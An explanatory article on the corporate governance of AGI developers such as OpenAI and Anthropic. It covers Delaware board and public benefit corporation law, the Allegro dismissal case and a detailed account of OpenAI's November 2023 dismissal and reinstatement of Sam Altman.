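# Corporate governance of AGI developers and how it holds up in an internal crisis

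## Boards, shares and the structures AGI developers have built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A handful of companies say they intend to build it, and the best known of these AGI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has owners, directors and officers, and corporate governance is the set of rules that determines which of them decides what. Several AGI developers have moved a long way from the usual rules. A nonprofit appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. At other developers, a founder holds most of the votes or a larger company owns the whole business.

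Conflict among a company's leaders is the hardest test of these arrangements. A board of directors has the legal right to dismiss a chief executive, but that right does not by itself determine whether the dismissal lasts. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned to the job five days later, although no court had overruled the board.

Control of an AGI developer depends on both formal authority and practical power. Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision under statute, charter, bylaws or contract. Practical power is the ability to make a decision hold or fail by giving or withholding staff, money, computing power or public support. A board can have complete formal authority but almost no practical power.

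### Who can dismiss whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware, whose law provides the basis for their formal governance. In a Delaware company, shareholders elect directors, who sit as a board and manage the company or oversee the people who do. The officers, led by the chief executive, run it from day to day. Two documents set out the details. The founders file the charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) with the state, and the bylaws are internal rules subordinate to it.

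Directors normally face election once a year. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and by default the candidates with the most votes win. If a company hasn't held its annual meeting within 30 days after the date set for it, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, to order one.

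Shareholders can also remove directors before their terms run out. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the shares can remove one director or the entire board without cause. If the board has staggered terms, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* gives the example of *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink a board. So when a board dismisses a chief executive who is also a director, that person usually stays on the board, with a vote and a right to information, until the shareholders act.

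By default, the board decides who a company's officers are. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), the Court of Chancery rejected a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers, because it interfered with one of the directors' most important functions. A charter can give shareholders that power, according to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, so anyone checking a particular company has to read its charter as well as its bylaws.

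By default, a board meeting is valid only if a majority of all the directors attend, which is called a quorum, and a majority of those present carries the vote. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the board, which would let three directors meet and two of them decide. They can also require a supermajority, a voting threshold higher than a simple majority, for decisions meant to be hard to take. Without a meeting, a board can act only if every director consents in writing. A chief executive with a board seat can refuse to sign, so a contested dismissal needs a meeting.

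One Delaware case involves most of these rules. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Dallas company that sold software to energy traders, and still held a majority of its voting power in 2012. The five-member board consisted of Klaassen, two directors from funds that had invested in Allegro, and two outsiders. Vice Chancellor Laster (2013) found in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* that the other four directors spent about three months deciding whether to dismiss Klaassen, and chose one of the outsiders, Raymond Hood, as his successor. They did not warn Klaassen. One of them later testified that the last thing they wanted was "an irate CEO with access to code", cash and employees. At the regular meeting on 1 November 2012, they asked him to leave the room and told the general counsel and the finance chief to secure the bank accounts and intellectual property. Then they called him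 back in and held the vote, in which he abstained.

Klaassen had most of the votes and tried to replace the board seven months after his dismissal, but he had signed away part of his power when he took the investors' money. The investors had their own class of shares with its own board seats, and an agreement limited how he could fill the others. The court let him remove one director and fill a vacant seat but refused his other changes, so he and his new appointee were only two of the five sitting directors. His dismissal also stood. Jacobs (2014), in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al*, wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that directors need no notice of a regular meeting or its agenda. Klaassen's claim that the directors had deceived him failed because he had gone along with his removal for months before objecting.

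With one more seat, Klaassen could have had a board willing to reappoint him. Different people often hold the rights to dismiss a chief executive and to choose the directors, and whoever chooses the directors can reverse the dismissal if they have enough time.

### Separating votes from money

Most of the unusual structures at AGI developers are ways of deciding who chooses the directors, and the main tool is the share class. A company's charter can create classes with different rights, such as ten votes a share or none. It can also reserve certain board seats for one class, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists five classes. A trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect a majority of the board, and the Class F share gives the co-founders 50.1% of general shareholder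 votes. Neither share carries a claim on the company's profits.

A controlling shareholder is, roughly, one who can decide who sits on the board. The Delaware Code defines the term more exactly for its rules on conflicted transactions. A person qualifies by holding a majority of the votes in director elections, by having the right to choose who fills a majority of the board seats, or by holding at least a third of the votes and also running the business, if together these give as much power as a majority of the votes would. On a plain reading, Anthropic has two controlling shareholders, the founders' company and the trust.

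A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit organisation that controls a for-profit company, usually through a right to appoint its directors. The nonprofit has no shareholders. Some nonprofits have voting members who elect the board, while at others the directors choose their own successors. Where directors choose their successors, no outside group can vote them out. This protects the mission from investors, but it also means that a poor board can last a long time.

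The trustees of an ordinary trust hold property for the benefit of named people, while those of a purpose trust hold it to serve a stated purpose. Trustees who hold shares can vote them, so a purpose trust with the right class of share can elect company directors without any investor having a say. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe how they built one for Anthropic as its outside lawyers. Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out. They can only elect and remove directors, who would then have to do it, and this extra step would slow them down in a fast conflict.

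### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its lawful purpose. How this duty applies to a decision about safety depends on the type of corporation.

In an ordinary corporation, directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and they may weigh other people's interests only as a means to that end. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) reports that the Court of Chancery restated this standard in July 2026. An ordinary board can still dismiss a chief executive for being reckless about safety, but it has to justify the decision by the risk to the company, such as lawsuits, lost customers or trouble with regulators. The board would find it much harder to justify a dismissal over harm that would fall entirely on outsiders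 and never affect the company.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors also owe duties of care and loyalty, but to the organisation and its charitable mission, and a state attorney general usually enforces those duties. A nonprofit board can therefore put the mission ahead of the value of a business it controls, even if the business's investors lose a lot of money.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between the two. It is a for-profit company with a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, are both PBCs. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's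 conduct, and the stated public benefit. The section contains no weights or order of priority for these interests.

Only shareholders can sue if the directors ignore the balance, and Section 367 requires them to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2,000,000 worth of shares, whichever is less.

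The two limits are far apart at these companies' valuations. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two per cent of that is $22 billion. Since the listing, a group with about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at the offer price, can bring the same suit. Going public therefore made the shareholding needed to enforce this part of the mission about 11,000 times smaller, although people often see a listing as a threat to a company's mission.

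Members of the public cannot go to court to argue that the board struck the wrong balance, because under section 365(b) a director owes them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit or any other interest that the company's conduct affects. Someone whom an AI system has injured may still have an ordinary claim for damages against the company. A safety charity could challenge the balance only if it bought enough shares to meet the threshold. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the public has a right to that report only if the charter or bylaws provide for it.

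Shareholders who do get into court face a standard that favors directors. The law treats a director's balancing decision as sound if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The July 2026 ruling, *Drakes Landing*, shows how broadly this protects directors. MPower Financing, a PBC, was running short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Directors of an ordinary corporation who hand over control like this must seek the best price for shareholders, but the court held that PBC directors have no such duty. It dismissed the case because the shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent and had complained only about how it tested the market for a better deal. It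 left open whether a court might examine the balancing itself more closely in a later case.

*Drakes Landing* was about a financing, so applying it to the dismissal of a chief executive takes an inference. The inference is modest because section 365(b) covers any decision that involves the balance. A PBC board that dismisses a profitable chief executive because it thinks he is dangerous should be fairly safe from shareholder lawsuits if it has informed itself properly. Taking the vacant job might give a director a conflict, as Hood admitted it did at Allegro, but owning shares does not by itself create one.

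The same protection covers a board that looks at a serious safety problem and decides to carry on. PBC status lets directors put safety first, but almost nobody can force them to, so the choice of directors matters much more at these companies than the wording of the mission.

### Why AGI developers left the ordinary form

The best-documented reason for these structures is fear that profit would override safety. A breakaway group of OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they worried that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough, as Bond (2026) recounts in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet restrain the companies building it. On that view, the restraint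 has to come from inside the company. Morley and colleagues drafted the design, so they are a good source on what their client wanted but a less useful one on whether it works, though they do call the trust an experiment.

A plain nonprofit, which might be enough if safety were the only concern, cannot sell shares in itself, and building frontier AI costs more than donors will give. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments for purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, against $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. The share offering brought in another $81.3 billion. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders also believed the company could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales too. The structure therefore had to admit investors but prevent them from taking control.

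The remaining worry is that one person might end up controlling the technology. The evidence on this is thinner and comes mostly from the design of the governance structures. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct it alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, which also develops AI and whose own listing left power concentrated with Elon Musk. No one knows how far seven old colleagues, two of them brother and sister, would restrain each other.

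These aims conflict. Large investors want some control in return for their money. Shielding the mission from investors means giving more power to founders or trustees, and giving founders more power renews the worry about concentrated control. No AGI developer has a structure that resolves all of these conflicts, and the structures differ largely in which danger the developer accepts.

There is a reasonable argument that these structures are a mistake. Shareholders in an ordinary company have one fairly measurable interest, an annual vote and the power to remove directors without giving a reason, and courts have spent generations working out what directors owe them. A director who must balance three interests can defend nearly any decision by pointing to whichever one it served. The law is also new. *Drakes Landing* was the first written decision on what PBC directors owe when control of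 the company changes hands. Leaders insulated from shareholders can also make serious mistakes. According to The Straits Times, Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls its shareholder votes, spent years resisting activist shareholders who were pressing for children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter.

That case is strongest against founder control, because the ordinary mechanism had no force at Meta. It is weaker as a defence of ordinary ownership for an AGI developer. Shareholders lose at most what they invested, while the harms that worry these companies' founders would fall on people who own no shares. An annual vote is also slow compared with a model release. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that PBC status might lead some investors to value the shares less. Anthropic then sold them above its advertised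 price range, and they opened higher still. Nobody can know what the shares would have sold for under an ordinary structure, but PBC status plainly did not keep investors from buying them.

### What it means for a decision to hold

An AGI developer is resilient if the people with formal authority can still make and uphold decisions during a conflict while the company keeps operating safely. This resilience can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

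Sometimes the board cannot make the decision because there aren't enough votes, the chief executive controls the directors' seats, or the directors don't know enough to act. Allegro came close to this in October 2010, when the investors' two directors were ready to consider replacing Klaassen. They would have needed a third vote, and the outsiders persuaded them to give him more time.

Others can also reverse a decision after the board has made it, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Shareholders with the formal authority to do so can replace the directors, or staff and business partners can use their practical power to make the decision too damaging to keep. Lower voting thresholds don't prevent this and may make it more likely, because two directors out of seven can then pass a resolution that hardly anyone else supports.

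A board's decision can also stand while the company falls apart. Within a month of his dismissal, Klaassen was hosting drinks for employees and disparaging the new management there. He also wrote to ExxonMobil, a major customer, that Allegro had become "very dysfunctional", and ExxonMobil put Allegro on a watch list of risky suppliers. Allegro survived. An AGI developer might lose its safety researchers along with everyone else, and someone would still have to guard the models it had already trained. If the staff left together for a rival with weaker oversight, the board would have upheld its decision but made the world less safe.

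A dismissal that holds up is not necessarily right. The courts in the Allegro case never ruled on whether Klaassen deserved to be removed, and the directors who removed him had interests of their own. The two investors wanted a profitable exit, and Hood replaced him as chief executive. A board that could dismiss a careful chief executive over a rumour, and withstand any challenge to the decision, would be highly resilient and very dangerous. Anyone designing a governance structure has to ask how the directors would find out that they were wrong, as well as whether their decision would hold.

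AGI developers have settled on four broad designs, which differ in who has the last formal word on the company's leadership.

| Design | Example | Who has the last formal word on leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Trust | Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors |
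| Founder control | SpaceX | Elon Musk, through his voting power |
| Parent company | Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's owner |

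## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost control in five days

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more capital than it could raise as a charity, so it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and staff could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation.

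Microsoft invested about $10 billion in cash and computing credits and received a minority stake in the subsidiary, but no seat or vote on the nonprofit's board. Employees held a stake through a holding company. The independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) pointed out when it announced Altman's dismissal.

### How four votes became enough

By the autumn of 2023, the venture capitalists Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left OpenAI's board. Nobody had replaced them, so six directors remained. Three were OpenAI executives, namely Altman, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging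 Technology.

Once departures had reduced the board from nine directors to six, a majority took four votes instead of five, and Sutskever and the three independents made exactly four. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony of October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had not planned it because it "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he had after the departures.

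OpenAI's bylaws also gave those four votes more power than they would have had in an ordinary company. A majority of the directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. When Allegro's directors dismissed Eldon Klaassen, he kept his board seat and his shares and used both to fight back. Altman, by contrast, could lose his job and his seat together, and the nonprofit had no shareholders he could appeal to.

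The majority was fragile, though. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper arguing that the release of ChatGPT had pushed companies such as Google and Meta to rush out their own products, possibly at the expense of safeguards. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*, Altman complained that the paper had harmed OpenAI and looked for support to remove her. Sutskever's testimony supports part of this. He thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, discussed Toner's removal with Altman, and at one point backed it. Toner also claims that Altman lied to other directors to get her removed. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that her claim matches earlier newspaper reports, but no public document confirms or refutes it.

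The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted on the day Altman returned, thought this quarrel explained the timing, because without Toner, Altman would have had a temporary majority. Altman could have used it to appoint a friendly director, then others, until he controlled the board permanently. This interpretation depends on Sutskever voting with Altman and Brockman, which would have given them three of the five remaining votes, enough to carry any appointment. Both sides had reason to think they would keep control of the board if they acted first.

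### A case built in secret

In October, two executives took complaints about Altman to the board that they had not felt able to share before. NBC San Diego's *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired* reports Toner's account of these conversations from a May 2024 podcast. The executives provided screenshots, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and told the directors they did not believe Altman would change.

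One of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for evidence. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also wrote a memo about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions.

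It is unclear how long all this took. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he collected evidence for about a year, while Gold and Delouya (2026), covering the same trial testimony in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, reported that he did so for months. In the deposition, the year referred to how long he had been considering the removal, and the request for screenshots came only after he had begun talking to the independent directors.

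Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo named several other people who could have confirmed or corrected her account, but Sutskever spoke to none of those the lawyers asked him about. He repeated a story from Murati about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman had once run. Murati had attributed the story to Brad Lightcap, another executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He did not check a similar story about Brockman because, he said, "It didn't occur to me". He later concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

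The board had its best options at this stage. The four directors could have interviewed the people in the memo under a lawyer's supervision. They could probably also have used their four votes to fill the empty seats with experienced directors, then considered Altman's dismissal with a larger majority. Either course risked alerting Altman, and they would have lost their majority if one of them changed their mind. The directors chose secrecy, which protected the vote but left them with little documented evidence and no allies.

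### Friday 17 November: the dismissal

Around noon Pacific time, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. He had five to ten minutes' notice. Within half an hour, Sutskever told Brockman the news on another call. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as an employee. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

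About half an hour later, the board announced that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no example, but said the lack of candor had made its job harder and that it no longer had confidence in him. It named Murati interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition".

Brockman resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. He had misjudged how employees would react, and said in the deposition that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

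That afternoon, the directors could still have explained the dismissal by giving staff one or two checkable incidents, or promised an outside investigation with a date for its findings. They could also have asked Murati beforehand whether she would defend the decision. She had supplied the evidence and, according to Sutskever, had discussed removing Altman with him "for a long time". The board seems to have assumed that she therefore supported the dismissal. But in testimony the court heard in May 2026, she said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

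### Saturday and Sunday: two days of bargaining

Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the phrase from The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation. His advisers included the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Altman says he first meant to accept the dismissal and others talked him into fighting it, but The New Yorker's account suggests he began organising at once. Both versions may be partly true, since Altman told the magazine he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls.

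Reporters at the time named Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive Capital, Sequoia and Tiger Global among the investors pressing for Altman's return. By Saturday 18 November the directors were discussing his return, and they agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.

After the dismissal, the executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account in his deposition, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and she said so more bluntly than he did. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought the answer that week was "definitely" no.

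The board also considered merging OpenAI with a competitor, Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for a merger that would put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders. Sutskever recalled that the Anthropic side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

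Some details of the talks with Anthropic remain contested. Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach, Toner or Anthropic, and other reports say only that Dario Amodei refused to negotiate. The directors may have been reasonably looking for someone who could keep the laboratory running, but the talks made it harder for them to present the dismissal as a way of strengthening OpenAI. Sutskever's objection was an early sign that the four directors no longer agreed on what should happen after the dismissal.

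On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, Lightcap and the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, were pushing for a new board. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* describes Murati as a champion of Altman's and Brockman's reinstatement during her two days as interim chief executive. The board therefore replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, after at least two technology executives reportedly turned the job down. Shear promised an investigation into Altman's dismissal.

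That weekend was the directors' last chance to bargain from a position of some strength. They still held every seat, most employees had not yet committed themselves in writing, and Altman had no new job. They could have suspended the dismissal during an outside inquiry and left Murati in charge. Altman might have refused, since he was asking for the resignation of every director who had voted against him, but the board would at least have made an offer that staff could understand. Instead, it chose a second interim chief executive, asking employees to accept a stranger, and still did not tell them why it had dismissed Altman.

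### Monday to Wednesday: the letter and the settlement

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI research team at the company, with Brockman, Pachocki and others joining him. The same day OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed it. The threat was credible partly because they could now go to Microsoft.

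Sutskever, who was still on the board, signed the letter demanding its resignation and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. In the deposition he said that fear for his equity was not the reason, although his lawyer would not let him put a value on his stake.

After Sutskever's reversal, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a legal majority, because Altman and Brockman were gone and only four directors remained. They could have refused to resign, but they would then have governed a company with about 25 committed employees, and Microsoft would have employed many of the others outside any nonprofit's control. They could still bargain over who would sit on the next board and on what terms.

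Altman and the board reached an agreement on the night of Tuesday 21 November, and OpenAI announced his return by the next day. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Ronan Farrow, a New Yorker reporter, says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving.

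In the settlement, the old directors kept Altman off the new board and obtained an inquiry into his conduct. These were real concessions, so "lost control" is a slightly unfair description of the settlement. But they lasted only until March 2024, when the inquiry ended and Altman rejoined the board.

### The reasons that came out later

Toner's first interview, in December 2023, added almost nothing to the original statement. Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying that the directors had wanted "to strengthen OpenAI", and she described an "intimidation tactic" the company used to get her to restore Altman. She gave examples only in May 2024, six months after the dismissal. She said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the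 company's few formal safety processes. She said each incident came with an innocent-sounding explanation, but after years of this the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

Toner again said that the board could not do its job because it could neither trust Altman nor get the information it needed, in an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*.

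Several of the participants later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move towards a for-profit business. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman, but the testimony is the best available evidence of the board's reasons, and it mostly supports the former directors' account of the facts.

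Murati's evidence matters most because the memo had relied on her so heavily. She testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had undermined her. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she also described Altman telling her, wrongly, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same incident, involving Kwon and a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The court in 2026 therefore heard firsthand an accusation that the directors had only secondhand in 2023.

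Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, supported Toner's complaint about ChatGPT. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication". Another former director, who had voted for the dismissal, told the jury in a recording that Altman's deception had created a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

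All of these witnesses have interests that could bias them. Murati now runs a rival AI company. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever also runs a competitor, but when he testified he still held a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, which if anything gave him a reason to go easy on Altman. Their accounts agree on the main point, that Altman told people things that were not true. They are weaker evidence that he meant to deceive, which is hard to prove from conflicting remarks to colleagues.

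On 12 May 2026, Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that was "very public" and "very painful". When Musk's lawyer confronted him with the accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it. The New Yorker reported that on a tense call shortly after the dismissal, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this but has not denied it.

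### What WilmerHale found

The new board's special committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected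 the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

Both camps could claim to have won. People who read the summary as clearing Altman tend to overlook its sentence about the board's discretion. A board may dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts him, and a rule that allowed this only when his conduct left no alternative would be strange.

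The finding that safety was not the cause counts against the popular theory that the directors had panicked over a dangerous product or a research breakthrough (rumours at the time concerned a project called Q*). But it does not contradict Toner's complaint that she could not rely on what Altman told her about safety processes, among other things. The directors may have had no particular worry about any product and still have decided that they would be unable to find out if one were dangerous.

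Toner and McCauley dispute the conclusion. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes their joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", which they had also told the investigators. The Decoder reported that they later objected that OpenAI had not explained how it reached its decision about Altman or shared the report inside or outside the company. Farrow says there was no written report and the board received the findings only in oral briefings. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the reasoning. A company's summary about its own chief executive deserves some caution, even when parts of it are unflattering to him.

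### Why the dismissal failed

Poor execution is the explanation with the best evidence. WilmerHale's list of omissions comes close to an official finding, and Sutskever, who had led the effort, agreed that the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Even thezvi, who argues in *OpenAI #12* that Altman provoked his own dismissal by lying to the board and trying to force Toner out, grants that the directors handled the dismissal badly.

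The vague public statement was part of that failure, but a more specific one might not have saved the decision. Staff heard that Altman had not been candid, but could not tell whether this meant fraud or a quarrel. An example might have kept some of them from signing the letter. But Murati knew the complaints better than any other employee, because many of them were hers, and she still wanted Altman to stay. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A fuller press release might not have persuaded the 745 people who signed, either.

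Money clearly contributed to employees' support for Altman, but nobody has measured how much. Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale at a valuation of $86 billion, which would have let employees cash out some of their shares, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Anyone holding shares therefore had a reason to want Altman back quickly. So did people who liked him, feared for their jobs, or thought the board had treated him badly, and the signatures on the employee letter are not enough to separate these motives. Toner has said that many employees also feared retaliation if they did not support him. That would help explain a signing rate as high as 97%, but there is no public survey of the signatories to test it.

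One criticism of the structure is that the directors depended on the chief executive for their knowledge of the company, so once they stopped believing him, they had almost nothing to go on except a single executive's collection of screenshots. The new board seems to have recognised the problem, because in March 2024 it created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, along with new committees and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. The empty board seats were another structural weakness. A board of nine would have needed a broader coalition to dismiss Altman. A coalition of five or six might have been harder to break in a weekend, though it might also never have formed.

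Some people argue that the structure did not fail, because the board's power worked exactly as written. The founders had wanted directors who could remove the chief executive against the wishes of investors, and four directors did so in an afternoon. No court blocked them, and Microsoft could not outvote them. Casey Newton recalled in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that less than two months before the firing, he had asked Toner on a conference stage whether she would really use the board's power to halt OpenAI's work, and she had declined to answer directly.

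This is correct as a description of formal authority. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats by agreement, and with D'Angelo they had the votes to keep them. It also explains Toner's remark about destroying the company, since a nonprofit board that may never let its business fail cannot make a real threat. But the directors dismissed Altman because they wanted someone else to run OpenAI, not because they wanted to close it. For that they needed the researchers to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying the computers, and the bylaws gave them no authority over either.

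The board's loss of control probably required both poor execution and a weak structure. A careless board can survive if nobody can punish its mistakes, and good preparation can sometimes save a board with powerful opponents. OpenAI's directors made their mistakes when nearly all the company's employees could leave together and an investor was ready to hire them. A single case cannot show whether better preparation would have been enough, but this one suggests that directors who consider only board votes overlook the people most able to reverse their decision.

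## Finding out who can reverse a board's decision

A board can easily look up its voting rules in the bylaws, but no similar document lists the people who could make the company unworkable if they disliked a decision. The directors have to identify those people themselves, preferably before a crisis.

### Mapping practical power

A map of who can reverse a board's decision should cover one decision at a time, because the people who would fight the dismissal of a chief executive might not mind a delayed release. The directors pick a decision and then list what the company cannot run without. For an AGI developer, the list includes at least its key researchers, computing power, cash, customers, public trust and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it). For each item, the directors ask who could withdraw it, how quickly, what they would lose by doing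 so, and which contracts, if any, would stop them.

The table gives rough answers for a typical developer. A real board would have to check each one against its own contracts.

| Resource | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Cost to them | What could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key researchers | The researchers themselves, especially if a rival hires them as a group | Days | Shares they have not yet earned, unless the rival replaces them | Share schedules, notice periods, limits on poaching |
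| Computing power | The cloud supplier | Hours in practice, perhaps months under the contract | Lost sales, and a loss on any stake it holds in the developer | A supply contract that rules out suspension over a change of leadership; a second supplier |
| Cash | Investors who have promised money but not yet paid it; lenders | Days to weeks | A fall in the value of what they already own | Commitments that do not depend on who is chief executive |
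| Model weights | Staff with access; the company that hosts them | Minutes | Lawsuits and possibly prosecution | Access controls, more than any contract |
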